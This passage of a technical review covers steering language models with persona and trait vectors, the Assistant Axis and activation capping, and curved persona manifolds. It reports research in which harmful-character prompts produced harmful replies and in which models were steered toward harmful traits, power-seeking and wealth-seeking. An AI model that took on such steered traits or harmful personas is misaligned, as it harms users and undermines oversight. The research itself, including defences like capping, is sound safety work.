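| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independent vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Re-fitted vectors | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The independent vectors moved the traits only 17% to 28% as far as the re-fitted ones did, while perplexity nearly tripled. Hoppe and colleagues report that the re-fitted vectors gave higher trait scores at any given perplexity, so a badly chosen strength doesn't fully explain the difference. Re-fitting also greatly reduced the cosine similarities between the vectors.

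This seems to contradict the near-perfect addition in PERSONA, but Feng and colleagues combined two difference vectors at one layer, while Hoppe and colleagues combined three classifier directions, usually at different layers. The studies don't show which difference matters. Re-fitting also gives the later classifiers more varied training data, which could improve their vectors even without interference. Testing the old and new vectors one at a time would distinguish between the two explanations.

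Both traits do appear in the same output, but not necessarily in the same sentence. The model responds to 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with one short sentence each. The judge then assesses extraversion from some sentences and neuroticism from others. A model could claim to love parties in one answer and to worry constantly in another without sounding like one person who is both outgoing and anxious. The answers are also self-descriptions, and what models report about themselves often differs from how they behave. For that reason, Feng and colleagues turned the items into everyday situations.

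Chia and colleagues tried another remedy so that they could steer toward many harmful traits at once. They collected activations from 500 varied prompts, found the directions in which these varied most, and removed the parts of the steering vectors outside those directions. They kept between 32 and 256 directions for the final models. This let them combine the vectors while keeping the replies mostly coherent. The result supports the idea that off-manifold components cause some of the damage, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, so weaker steering probably accounts for some of the improvement.

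### An average that keeps its originality

For creative writing, Pai and colleagues averaged the vectors instead of adding them. They steered at layer 20 with a strength of 2, and a judge model rated answers for originality from 1 to 5 on four kinds of task, such as finding unusual uses for a mug. Averaging the vectors raised the mean score across the four kinds of task from 3.3 to 4.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.4 to 4.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma-3-4B already scored 4.9, so it had almost no room to improve. When a prompt asked for several roles at once, the mean scores were 3.4 for Llama, 3.6 for Qwen and 4.9 for Gemma.

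The gain is large, but originality doesn't measure whether several personas are present. When Pai and colleagues blended between one and seven vectors in Llama, every blend that included the "creative professional" scored very high, and adding more than three vectors brought no further significant improvement. The creative vector may therefore account for most of the gain, even though averaging reduces each vector's effective strength to only 0.29 in a blend of seven at strength 2.

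To look for both personas inside the model, the researchers measured how far steering moved each layer's activations along the creative and environmentalist vectors. Steering with the average of the two vectors moved the activations towards both personas, while a prompt asking for both roles moved them towards the creative professional and away from the environmentalist. The averaged vector's result was guaranteed at layer 20, because the researchers added both vectors there. In later layers, it shows that both additions persist, but not that the text expresses both personas. The hospital proposal also left that uncertain.

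### From the assistant to everyone else

Adding trait vectors asks a model to show several traits together. Moving along a difference vector should instead exchange one persona for another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a direction between the helpful assistant that chat models play by default and the average of many other characters. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

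1. With the help of another model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, lawyer, bard and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model fully played the role, showed some of it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it.
4. The researchers averaged the activations for each role that had enough suitable replies, and did the same for replies in which the model acted as itself.
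5. They subtracted the mean of all fully played roles from the assistant's average.

The result is called the Assistant Axis. A separate analysis suggests that the contrast is important in the models' representations and isn't just a product of this subtraction. Lu and colleagues found the direction along which the roles differed most, and its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was more than 0.71 at the middle layer. This direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at one end of it, but at intermediate positions on the other main directions.

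The far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, so most of what is specific to any one of them cancels out. In the two-number example, averaging many characters would cancel the pirate's association with the sea and the poet's with the court, but keep the theatricality they share. The real axis looks similar, with "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" among the traits most opposed to the assistant, and "transparent" and "grounded" on the assistant's side.

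### Small, middle and extreme steps

To see what happens along the way, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, lawyer and debugger. They had noticed that unsteered models usually take on such roles while still calling themselves an AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?" and steered away from the assistant at every token. The behaviour changed in stages:

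- With no steering, Qwen, in the role of an economist, answered that it was a language model from Alibaba.
- With moderate steering, the economist was born in São Paulo, and a debugger became "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience.
- With stronger steering, the debugger was called C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code".

At the extreme, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often kept inventing human lives. Before that point, Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities with invented names, and Llama was split evenly between the two.

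In the middle of this path, the model fully plays the role in its prompt rather than a mixture of the assistant and a mystic. A natural reading is that steering first weakens the assistant's identity, and the prompt determines what replaces it. The direction imposes its own style only further along the path. This fits the algebra of the difference vector, which subtracts the assistant's features without adding a particular character.

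Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude about the midpoint. Lu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, not of the distance between the assistant and the average character, so the mystical style may lie well beyond the average character rather than between the two endpoints. They also pooled the replies to 1,000 combinations of prompts and questions at each strength, which can hide sudden switches.

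Steering in the opposite direction, towards the assistant, gives further evidence of a trade. Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign the model a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering lowered the rate significantly, usually because the model gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

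The same shift appears in models that have had no assistant training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which only continue text. Steering towards the assistant made the models complete "My job is to" more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose.

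Instead of adding a fixed amount, one can also set a minimum position on the axis. Let v be the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and let τ be the minimum. The method, called activation capping, replaces h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

This does nothing while the activation is on the assistant's side of τ, and otherwise moves it back to τ. Lu and colleagues set τ near the assistant's usual position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the character prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. Moving partway back along the line can therefore be useful, even when nobody chooses a steering strength for each prompt.

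But the position on the axis doesn't identify the character. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn of a conversation, then made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant on this axis, the more often the second was harmful, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

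### Reading a trait from a position

Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation relies on a stronger assumption, that a position on a line can measure how much of a trait the model has. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proposed it because personality questionnaires give models different scores when the wording changes slightly. For each trait, they record the model's mean activation under a prompt that discourages the trait (a), one that encourages it (b) and a neutral one (n). They then compute

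t = (n − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²,

which is the position of the neutral activation along the line from a to b. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 become 0 or 1. A judge rates only the replies at the two ends, and the estimated score is

s = (1 − t)s_a + t·s_b.

If the ends score 10 and 90 and t is 0.4, the estimate is 42. No one has to rate the neutral replies.

The method is very consistent. Ma and colleagues tried ten variants of each set of prompts in three models, and the method's scores always had the smallest spread. For Qwen-2.5-7B's extraversion, the standard deviation across different questions was 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 when a judge rated open-ended answers directly. But consistency doesn't show that the score is right, since a method that always returned 50 would have no spread.

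A better check is whether the estimates agree with the direct ratings. These are the averages across different questions:

| Trait | Qwen-2.5-7B, direct | Qwen-2.5-7B, interpolated | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, interpolated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 82.5 | 83.6 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 90.5 | 87.6 | 97.7 | 86.6 |
| Extraversion | 58.8 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 51.0 |
| Agreeableness | 93.3 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
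| Neuroticism | 28.8 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 32.1 |

The two methods agree closely on openness and agreeableness, where scores are near the top of the scale, but differ on the other traits. Qwen scores much higher than Llama on extraversion by direct rating, but lower by interpolation. Llama's neuroticism score is nearly three times as high by interpolation as by direct rating. An S-shaped relationship between position and behaviour could explain the neuroticism gap, because near the low end of such a curve the trait is weaker than a straight line predicts. It would not explain all of the gaps, and the direct ratings of extraversion are unstable.

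Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it relies on the assumption that a trait's score responds almost linearly to small changes in the activation. The distance from a discouraging prompt to an encouraging one may not be small, and the response may not stay linear over larger changes. In Feng and colleagues' tests, half the steering strength produced between 37% and 87% of the change. This doesn't refute the method, because adding a vector is not the same as changing a prompt. A more direct test would use prompts that ask for a trait to different degrees, and compare the position of each activation with ratings of the replies.

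The formula also doesn't measure how far the neutral activation is from the line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be near the line, particularly if a trait's effects follow a curve, and suggest using more than two reference points. In the two-number example, the line from the pirate at (4, 1) to the court poet at (4, 5) has its midpoint at (4, 3). Plain prose is at (1, 3), which gives t = 0.5 and places it exactly halfway between the two, although it has none of the theatrical style they share.

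## Paths among two thousand personas: straight lines against curved ones

Two reference points can't show whether the space between them is curved, so Rui Xu, Yinghui Xu and Libo Wu collected about 2,000 for *PersonaManifold* (September 2026). They wanted to find a curved route between the activations for two whole characters that stays near other activations from ordinary use, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done for weekdays. They report that a model behaves more coherently when steered along this route than along the straight line, and their numbers mostly support this. But coherence is different from inheritance, which would mean that the character at the midpoint has recognisable traits of both endpoints.

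### From character descriptions to a graph

The researchers used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered about 1,500 short descriptions of people, covering many professions and values, and 500 literary characters. Each description became a system prompt.
2. Each model answered 40 questions as every persona. One asks what the persona would do with an envelope of cash in an empty hotel hallway.
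3. They recorded the activation at the last token of each answer in one middle layer, subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona, and averaged over the 40 questions. This gave one persona vector per character.
4. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, about 110 of them in Llama, and gave every link a length.
5. They defined the distance between any two personas as the length of the shortest chain of links between them.

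A link is longer if its two personas differ in a way that is rare in their part of the space. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the main directions in which a persona's neighbours vary, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along them. A step u away from the persona then has the squared length

Σ (u · vₐ)² / λₐ,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each difference therefore counts in local standard deviations instead of raw activation units. The sum covers only the main directions, so a step in any other direction adds nothing to the length. This is odd, because those are the rarest differences of all and should cost the most. The damage is probably limited, since links join only near neighbours.

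Two standard estimators give 15 to 23 main directions, depending on the model and layer. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components to capture 70% of the variation among their role vectors. Neither count is evidence of curvature, because a flat sheet and a bent one have the same number of dimensions. A better hint is that capturing 99% of the variation among all the personas took 200 to 500 dimensions. A curved surface can span more dimensions than it has. The weekday circle, for example, spans two dimensions, although one number gives the position along it. But noise also spreads over many dimensions, and averaging 40 answers doesn't remove all of it.

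### Predicting which characters behave alike

If the graph reflects something real, personas that are close in it should also behave alike. To test this, the researchers asked every persona 150 further questions about morals, risk, conflict and similar topics, and measured how much each pair's answers differed. They then built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaves much like it and one that behaves very differently. A distance measure gets a triplet right if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

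| Distance between persona vectors | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, directions rescaled | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Graph, ordinary link lengths | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph, rescaled link lengths | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The graph does better in all three models, and it still does better when only multiple-choice answers count (accuracy in Llama rises from 60.2% to 65.2%). But part of the improvement doesn't come from curvature, because rescaling the directions leaves the space flat and still gains 2.2 points in Llama. The graph with ordinary lengths gains 3.7 points, and the two gains add up to nearly the full 6.1. Even the 3.7 is uncertain, because an ablation that used ordinary lengths in the researchers' own graph scored only 63.8%, two points below the apparently equivalent method in the table.

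None of these distances closely matches differences in behaviour. The triplets were easy, because the "different" persona had to be at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour as the "similar" one. Psychology students who read a sample of the answers agreed with the labels 86% of the time.

### Between a paediatrician and a lawyer

For steering, the researchers took the shortest chain between two personas, smoothed it into a curve and picked ten points along it. They rescaled the vector at each point so that its length changed evenly from one endpoint to the other, then added it to the residual stream. They compared this with steering by the plain weighted average of the two persona vectors.

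They divided the graph distance by the straight-line distance for each pair, and took a high ratio as a sign of a strongly curved region. One high-ratio pair ran from a paediatrician who avoids conflict to a combative trial lawyer. The model had to respond to a colleague who had criticised its work in front of others. At the endpoints, the paediatrician thanked the colleague and suggested talking later, while the lawyer rebutted the criticism on the spot. So both persona vectors worked on their own, at least on this question, unlike the two film directors' vectors.

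The reply at the midpoint of the straight line began "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism" and then took each side in turn. At the midpoint of the curve, the model acknowledged the valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

The researchers scored such paths in three ways:

- Coherence is the average similarity between the model's replies over 20 turns of dialogue at the same point on the path.
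- Smoothness is the share of steps along the path on which a Big Five score moves towards its value at the far end.
- Adherence measures how close the points on the path are to the nearest real persona.

These are Llama's scores for 50 pairs from the quarter with the highest ratios:

| Path | Coherence | Smoothness | Adherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| SLERP | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
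| Smoothed path, ordinary link lengths | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Chain of real personas, no smoothing | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Smoothed path, rescaled link lengths | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

On the 50 pairs from the lowest quarter, the straight line scored 0.68 for coherence and 0.65 for smoothness, and the curve scored 0.70 and 0.67. In Mistral, SLERP scored slightly higher than the curve on both. There is no clear advantage for these pairs, as the researchers expected, because the two paths almost coincide.

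Three students also rated 100 dialogues from 1 to 5 on how much the persona felt like "a coherent, real person". Dialogues from the curve averaged 3.82 and those from the straight line 3.41. The gap was 0.73 points for high-ratio pairs and only 0.07 for low-ratio ones. These ratings are the best evidence that the difference in coherence is real, since they don't depend on an automatic score.

### What produces the gain

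Lost length is a minor cause here, although it was a leading possible explanation for the two directors. SLERP, which avoids this loss, recovers only 0.02 of the 0.14 difference in coherence and 0.03 of the 0.17 difference in smoothness.

The unsmoothed chain, which goes from one real persona to the next without fitting a curve through them, recovers much more of the coherence gain: 64% in Llama, 71% in Qwen and all of it in Mistral. It recovers only about a third of the smoothness gain in each model. Most of the coherence gain therefore comes from steering towards characters the model has played, while moving gradually between them accounts for most of the smoothness gain.

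The choice of personas along the path also matters. With ordinary link lengths, the smoothed path gets about half of each gain. Rescaling the lengths adds the rest, presumably by sending the path through different personas.

The chains are probably short, because each persona in Llama has about 110 neighbours and each of those has about 110 of its own. Two or three links could connect many of the 2,000 personas, although overlapping neighbourhoods make some chains longer. If the chain between the paediatrician and the lawyer is that short, one or two other characters largely determine the midpoint. The paper doesn't name the characters on any of its paths, though naming them would have been the most direct way to show what the curve passes through.

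### Coherence and inheritance

If the model at the midpoint became a third character from the pool, such as a bus driver, its replies would resemble one another about as much as the paediatrician's or the lawyer's do. It would then score about 0.72, the average at the endpoints, despite having inherited nothing from either. A model that gave the same bland answer to everything would score even higher.

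A true mixture would also lower the coherence score. If ten of 20 replies come from the paediatrician and ten from the lawyer, 90 of the 190 pairs of replies share a speaker and 100 do not. If replies by the same speaker have a similarity of 0.72 and replies by different speakers 0.17, the average is 0.43, the same as the mean score at the midpoint of the straight line for high-ratio pairs. (The curve's midpoint scored 0.66.) The figure of 0.17 is made up, so this match doesn't show that the straight line produces mixtures, only that its lower coherence doesn't rule them out.

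The sample replies point to another possibility, that a model speaks for both characters within one answer. The researchers label the reply at the straight line's midpoint between the paediatrician and the lawyer incoherent because it contains two incompatible stances. It is a poor reply to a colleague, but it is better evidence of a mixture than the curve's reply, since a reader could identify both characters from it. The curve's "measured professional" does lie between them on a scale from yielding to fighting, but an unsteered assistant might well give the same advice, and the paper includes no unsteered reply for comparison.

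The other published example, the pair from an earlier section whose straight midpoint gave a reply about wanting both a spreadsheet and an adventure, is more favourable to the curve. On the curve, the reply is to check the company's finances and the cost of living, visit the city to see how it feels, and accept only if both turn out well. The accountant's caution and the artist's intuition both survive and combine into a plausible way of deciding. This is what inheritance should look like, though the example is only one reply to one question.

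Smoothness comes closer to measuring inheritance, because it tracks whether traits move from one endpoint to the other. But random scores would move in the right direction on about half the steps, and the straight line's scores of 0.52 in Llama, 0.49 in Qwen and 0.47 in Mistral are no better than that. A sudden switch would score about the same, since the expected score is 0.55 if one step in ten carries the whole change and the other nine are noise. The researchers mention that trait ratings on straight paths "plateau or oscillate", and we would expect plateaus from the experiments with pairs of prompts.

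The curve's 0.69 shows real progress along the five traits, but it leaves most of the character unmeasured, since the same paper finds 15 to 23 dimensions of variation. A moderately agreeable, moderately outgoing school administrator could fall between the paediatrician and the lawyer on every Big Five scale without having any characteristics specific to either.

Adherence adds little, because the researchers built the curve out of real personas and then measured its closeness to them. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A chain whose points are all real personas should score 1, yet the unsmoothed chain scored 0.57. Points between two linked personas would lower the score somewhat, but it could fall to 0.57 only if a single link were almost as long as the distance between the two characters farthest apart in the pool.

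The researchers could have run a better test by putting their 150 behavioural questions to the steered model at the midpoint and measuring how far its answers were from those of each endpoint, the personas along the path, and the unsteered model. If the midpoint inherits from its endpoints, its answers should be closer to both than an arbitrary persona's are, and should share more with each than the unsteered model's do. The paper reports no such distances for steered replies.

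### What the ratio measures

The claim that curvature causes the straight line's problems depends on the ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance. The researchers treat a ratio of 1 as flat. They report that the ratio is most often between 1.15 and 1.25, exceeds 1.2 for about 60% of random pairs, and exceeds 1.5 for the top quarter.

A ratio of this kind is meaningful if both distances use the same units, but here the graph distance is in local standard deviations and the straight-line distance is in raw activation units. Doubling every activation would double the straight-line distance and leave the graph distance almost unchanged. This would halve the ratio without changing the shape. The paper describes no rescaling that would make the ratio 1 in a flat space. Either the researchers rescaled the distances and didn't report it, or the threshold has no geometric meaning.

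When the squared lengths of all the links from a persona are averaged using its own variances, the variances cancel and the result is the number of main directions. With 22 directions, a typical link has a length of about √22 ≈ 4.7, whether the neighbours are crowded together or far apart.

Even a common unit would not solve the problem. In a flat cloud of personas that is four times as wide in one direction as in the other, a pair separated along the narrow direction gets a ratio four times as high as a pair separated by the same straight-line distance along the wide direction. The "most curved" quarter may therefore consist partly of pairs that differ in unusual ways, and such pairs may also be harder to average for reasons unrelated to curvature.

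Sparse data also inflates the ratio. A chain through scattered points zigzags, so it is longer than the direct line even in flat space. A grid with only two points along each of 20 dimensions would require about a million personas, and the researchers had 2,000. They tested their distance estimates on a rolled-up sheet and a sphere, where the true distances are known, and the estimates correlated with those distances at 0.86 to 0.94. However, both surfaces have only two dimensions and the tests used 5,000 points. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy is probably lower for personas.

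They also say that the graph keeps paths in regions dense with data, but the nearly constant link length suggests a slight pull towards sparse regions. In *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012), Alamgir and von Luxburg prove that if every link counts the same, the shortest paths favour sparse regions and take large detours around dense ones. Links span more distance where points are sparse, so a path needs fewer of them to cover the same distance. Rescaling by local variance has the same effect if the neighbours vary equally in all directions. The effect is small in 20 dimensions, where each unit of distance counts for only about 41% more in a region 1,000 times as dense. The path still runs from one real persona to another, but the method doesn't favour dense regions.

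A separate analysis computes a curvature score for each persona from how much the neighbourhoods of linked personas overlap. Professions tend to have positive scores and fictional characters negative ones. The difference persists among personas with similar local density, which the researchers take as proof that it isn't a side effect of sampling. They also describe the professions as dense clusters and the fictional characters as isolated. If so, density and curvature scores should rise together, but their correlation was only 0.08. Points on a flat plane can also get positive scores inside a cluster and negative ones between clusters, so the scores may reflect how personas group together rather than the curvature of the space.

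### Other attempts to measure curvature

No one appears to have published a replication of *PersonaManifold*. The closest independent work is *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), which studied four behaviours, such as seeking power, and four tones, such as humour, in two small models. The researchers trained neural networks to compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the length of the straight line between their compressed versions. The ratio was often well above 1, and they conclude that activation space is not linear.

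This ratio has the same weakness. The path's length is measured in activation units but the straight line's length is measured in the units of the compressed space, so a perfectly flat reconstruction that enlarged every distance threefold would give a ratio of 3 for every pair.

The steering results from Raval and colleagues are more informative. They moved activations along curves that bend with the data, and report that this consistently worked better than straight-line steering, most of all for concepts with high ratios. This supports the idea that a curved path can be better. But they moved from a neutral answer towards a single trait, so the result doesn't show what a model does halfway between two characters.

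The geodesic, or shortest path, depends on how one measures length, not on the model alone. Wurgaft and colleagues make this explicit, since straight steering follows the shortest path if every region counts equally, and their curved alternative comes from a measure deliberately chosen to make distances longer off the manifold. Recovering a surface from a sample takes further assumptions. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which also steers along learned curves, lists some of them, including low noise around the surface, and calls them "unverified and likely violated" for language models. The 2,000 personas also weren't sampled independently, as is usually required, because the researchers deliberately picked literary characters with rare combinations of traits.

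A simple control would be to draw 2,000 random points from a flat cloud with the same overall variances as the persona vectors and run them through the same program. If the ratios came out similar, they would not be evidence of a bend. The researchers have released their code, so this would take far less work than repeating the experiment.

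## Do curved representations refute the linear representation hypothesis?

The evidence that personas lie on a curved surface is weak, but the evidence that weekdays lie on a circle is much better. Whether such a curve counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. The circle contradicts the claim that every concept has a single direction, but it is compatible with the claim that models store concepts as vectors that add up. And if later layers read activations linearly, a straight path between two points on a curve should miss the values between them.

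### Versions of the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. They take the distinction from Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and they count the weekday circle as one. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a result for one feature is little evidence about another, and the hypothesis has to be tested again in each new model.

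They therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best illustration is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Its representation of the board seemed nonlinear because linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but linear probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

Strong and weak versions differ in how many features they cover. Yao and colleagues point to another difference, which is what each version asserts about a feature. Four claims matter for interpolation, roughly from weak to strong:

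| Claim | Content | What a failed midpoint shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | A linear probe can recover the concept from the activation. | Nothing. The probe's score at the midpoint is always the average of its scores at the ends. |
| Steering | Adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output. | Little, if the whole vector still works. |
| Adding | Each feature has one direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of these directions. | Little, because the claim doesn't specify how later layers respond to a sum. |
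| Interpolating | Straight-line distance reflects difference in meaning, and points between two activations have meanings in between. | The claim is false for that pair. |

The third is close to how the hypothesis is usually stated. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, describes a layer as representing its features by a weighted sum of vectors.

The two film directors' vectors failed at the endpoints, so that experiment is evidence about steering but does not test interpolation. The effects of the inventive and nervous vectors added up almost perfectly, which supports the claim about adding. Only experiments with two working endpoints test interpolation. Among these, the results for averaged task vectors partly support the claim about interpolation, while those for blended words and unrelated prompts mostly count against it. A sudden change in probability is not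 enough to refute the claim, since a linear model's S-curve can be just as steep.

Yao and colleagues also show why evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to another. Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the next layer so that the model's output stays the same. A steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same scores. If A doubles the first coordinate, it doubles the first entry of the steering vector and halves the first entry of the probe. So the direction that detects a concept need not be the direction to add to steer toward it.

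By the same algebra, the midpoint of Aa and Ab is A times the midpoint of a and b, so the straight-line midpoint is the same point in any such coordinates. This is an advantage of the straight line. Angles and distances change with the coordinates, so the SLERP path and the shortest route along a manifold change too.

### Why a model would bend a scale

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why a model might store a simple scale, such as the year, on a curve. Each layer of a network begins by taking linear readouts of its input. If the years lie on a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily from one end to the other, whereas on a curve it can be high for 1980 and low for both 1970 and 1990. In their construction, a curve that makes every polynomial up to degree p available to a linear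 readout uses p + 2 dimensions.

To see how curvature affects midpoints, suppose a model stores each year as the pair (z, z²), where z is −1 for 1970, 0 for 1980 and 1 for 1990. One readout takes the first number, which gives the year. Another takes 1 minus the second number, which detects years near 1980.

| Activation | Year readout | "Near 1980" readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970: (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
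| 1980: (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1990: (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Straight midpoint of 1970 and 1990: (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

At the straight midpoint, the first readout indicates 1980 and the second indicates that the year is far from 1980. No real year produces this combination, so training does not push later layers to handle it well. The midpoint fails because both readouts are linear. Each one's value there is the average of its values at the endpoints, so a detector that reads zero at both endpoints also reads zero at the midpoint.

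Llama 2 7B appears to contain both kinds of readout. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) recorded its activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He then searched for smooth functions of the release year that a linear readout can predict. The most predictable function was very close to the year itself. Others rose and fell, and after a change of axes they roughly picked out separate decades. On held-out works, linear readouts predicted five of these decade-like functions with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44, so they separate the decades only partly.

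Modell and colleagues had earlier looked at the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far each one was from 1900 along the links. Ordering the years by this distance matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when GPT-2 came out.

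On that scale, the point halfway along the curve from 1900 to 1999 is about 1970. So a curved path can pass through every year in order and still put 1950 well before the middle. The researchers tried the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, which makes the 0.99 less impressive than if they had predicted it. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, their first guess, a circle with evenly spaced days, gave a correlation of 0.97.

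They also prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on how far apart the values are, and falls as they separate, then lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept. This supports using distance along the curve as a measure of meaning, but not the straight line between distant values.

### What stays linear on a curve

Curved representations are compatible with the idea that activations are sums. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, writes that the earlier paper conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second much more important and defines it by two properties: combining features adds their vectors, and making a feature more intense lengthens its vector. A circle of weekdays can have both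 properties. Modell likewise considers curved manifolds compatible with the hypothesis.

This defence says little unless the subspace has few dimensions. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so finding a six-dimensional subspace that contains the seven weekdays would tell us nothing about the model. A plane captures most of their arrangement, though, and that is a finding about the model. If a concept had many values and its curve wound through hundreds of dimensions, saying that it lies in a subspace would tell us almost nothing.

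Olah's second property explains much of why steering works better than interpolation. If lengthening a vector changes only the intensity, then each point on the curve defines a ray from the centre with a fixed meaning. Making a reply more nervous moves along one ray, and a fixed vector is the right tool for that. Moving from a pirate to a court poet crosses from one ray to another, so it changes what the model represents as well as how strongly. Strength can be linear in this sense even if identity is not. (The ratings of trait vectors suggest that the response to strength isn't proportional either, but it does at least go in one direction.)

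However, the definition makes no clear prediction for a midpoint inside a single feature. One can describe the straight midpoint of Monday and Thursday either as a very faint Tuesday-or-Wednesday or as Monday and Thursday each at half strength. Both descriptions satisfy addition and scaling. The later layers determine which one matters, and Llama 3.1 8B's answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

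Olah also suggests a test for telling a continuous feature from separate features that occur together. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature. Weekdays largely fail this test, because Llama represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle's plane. They then look like seven separate directions, which gives the older view some support. But seven directions in a plane overlap heavily, so they can't be the nearly independent directions that the view usually assumes.

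A straight line is also a good approximation over short distances. On a circle of radius r, the midpoint between two points separated by an angle θ falls short of the circle by

r(1 − cos(θ/2)),

which is roughly rθ²/8 for small angles. Halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. This is why the midpoint stays near the circle for neighbouring days but not for days that are three apart. A model that needs only a small correction may never move far enough for the curve to matter.

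A vector that turns one day into the next can fail when added to a different day. Take the vector from Monday to Tuesday on the weekday circle and add it to Friday. The result points closest to Thursday, so the "next day" vector has moved the model back a day. This contradicts one of the claims that Yao and colleagues describe, that a relation corresponds to a constant offset between pairs. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn would take every day to the next one. Rotation is a linear map, although it isn't the addition of a vector, so it is misleading to call even this failure "nonlinear".

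### What curved steering gains

If the right direction depends on position, a method that recomputes it at every step should beat a fixed vector. Raval and colleagues tested this on eight concepts in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their method works as follows:

1. It maps the training activations into a new space whose coordinates include squares or cubes of the old ones, and keeps the main directions of variation. (This is kernel principal component analysis with a polynomial of degree two or three.)
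2. It computes the difference vector between the two classes in that space.
3. For each new token, it maps the current activation into the space, moves it along the difference vector and maps the result back approximately.
4. It restores whatever part of the original activation the mapping had lost.

A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in activation space, and its size and direction depend on the starting point. The baseline was an ordinary difference vector. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows give the increase in a judge's score out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction from people.

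| Concept | Llama, curved | Llama, fixed | Phi, curved | Phi, fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

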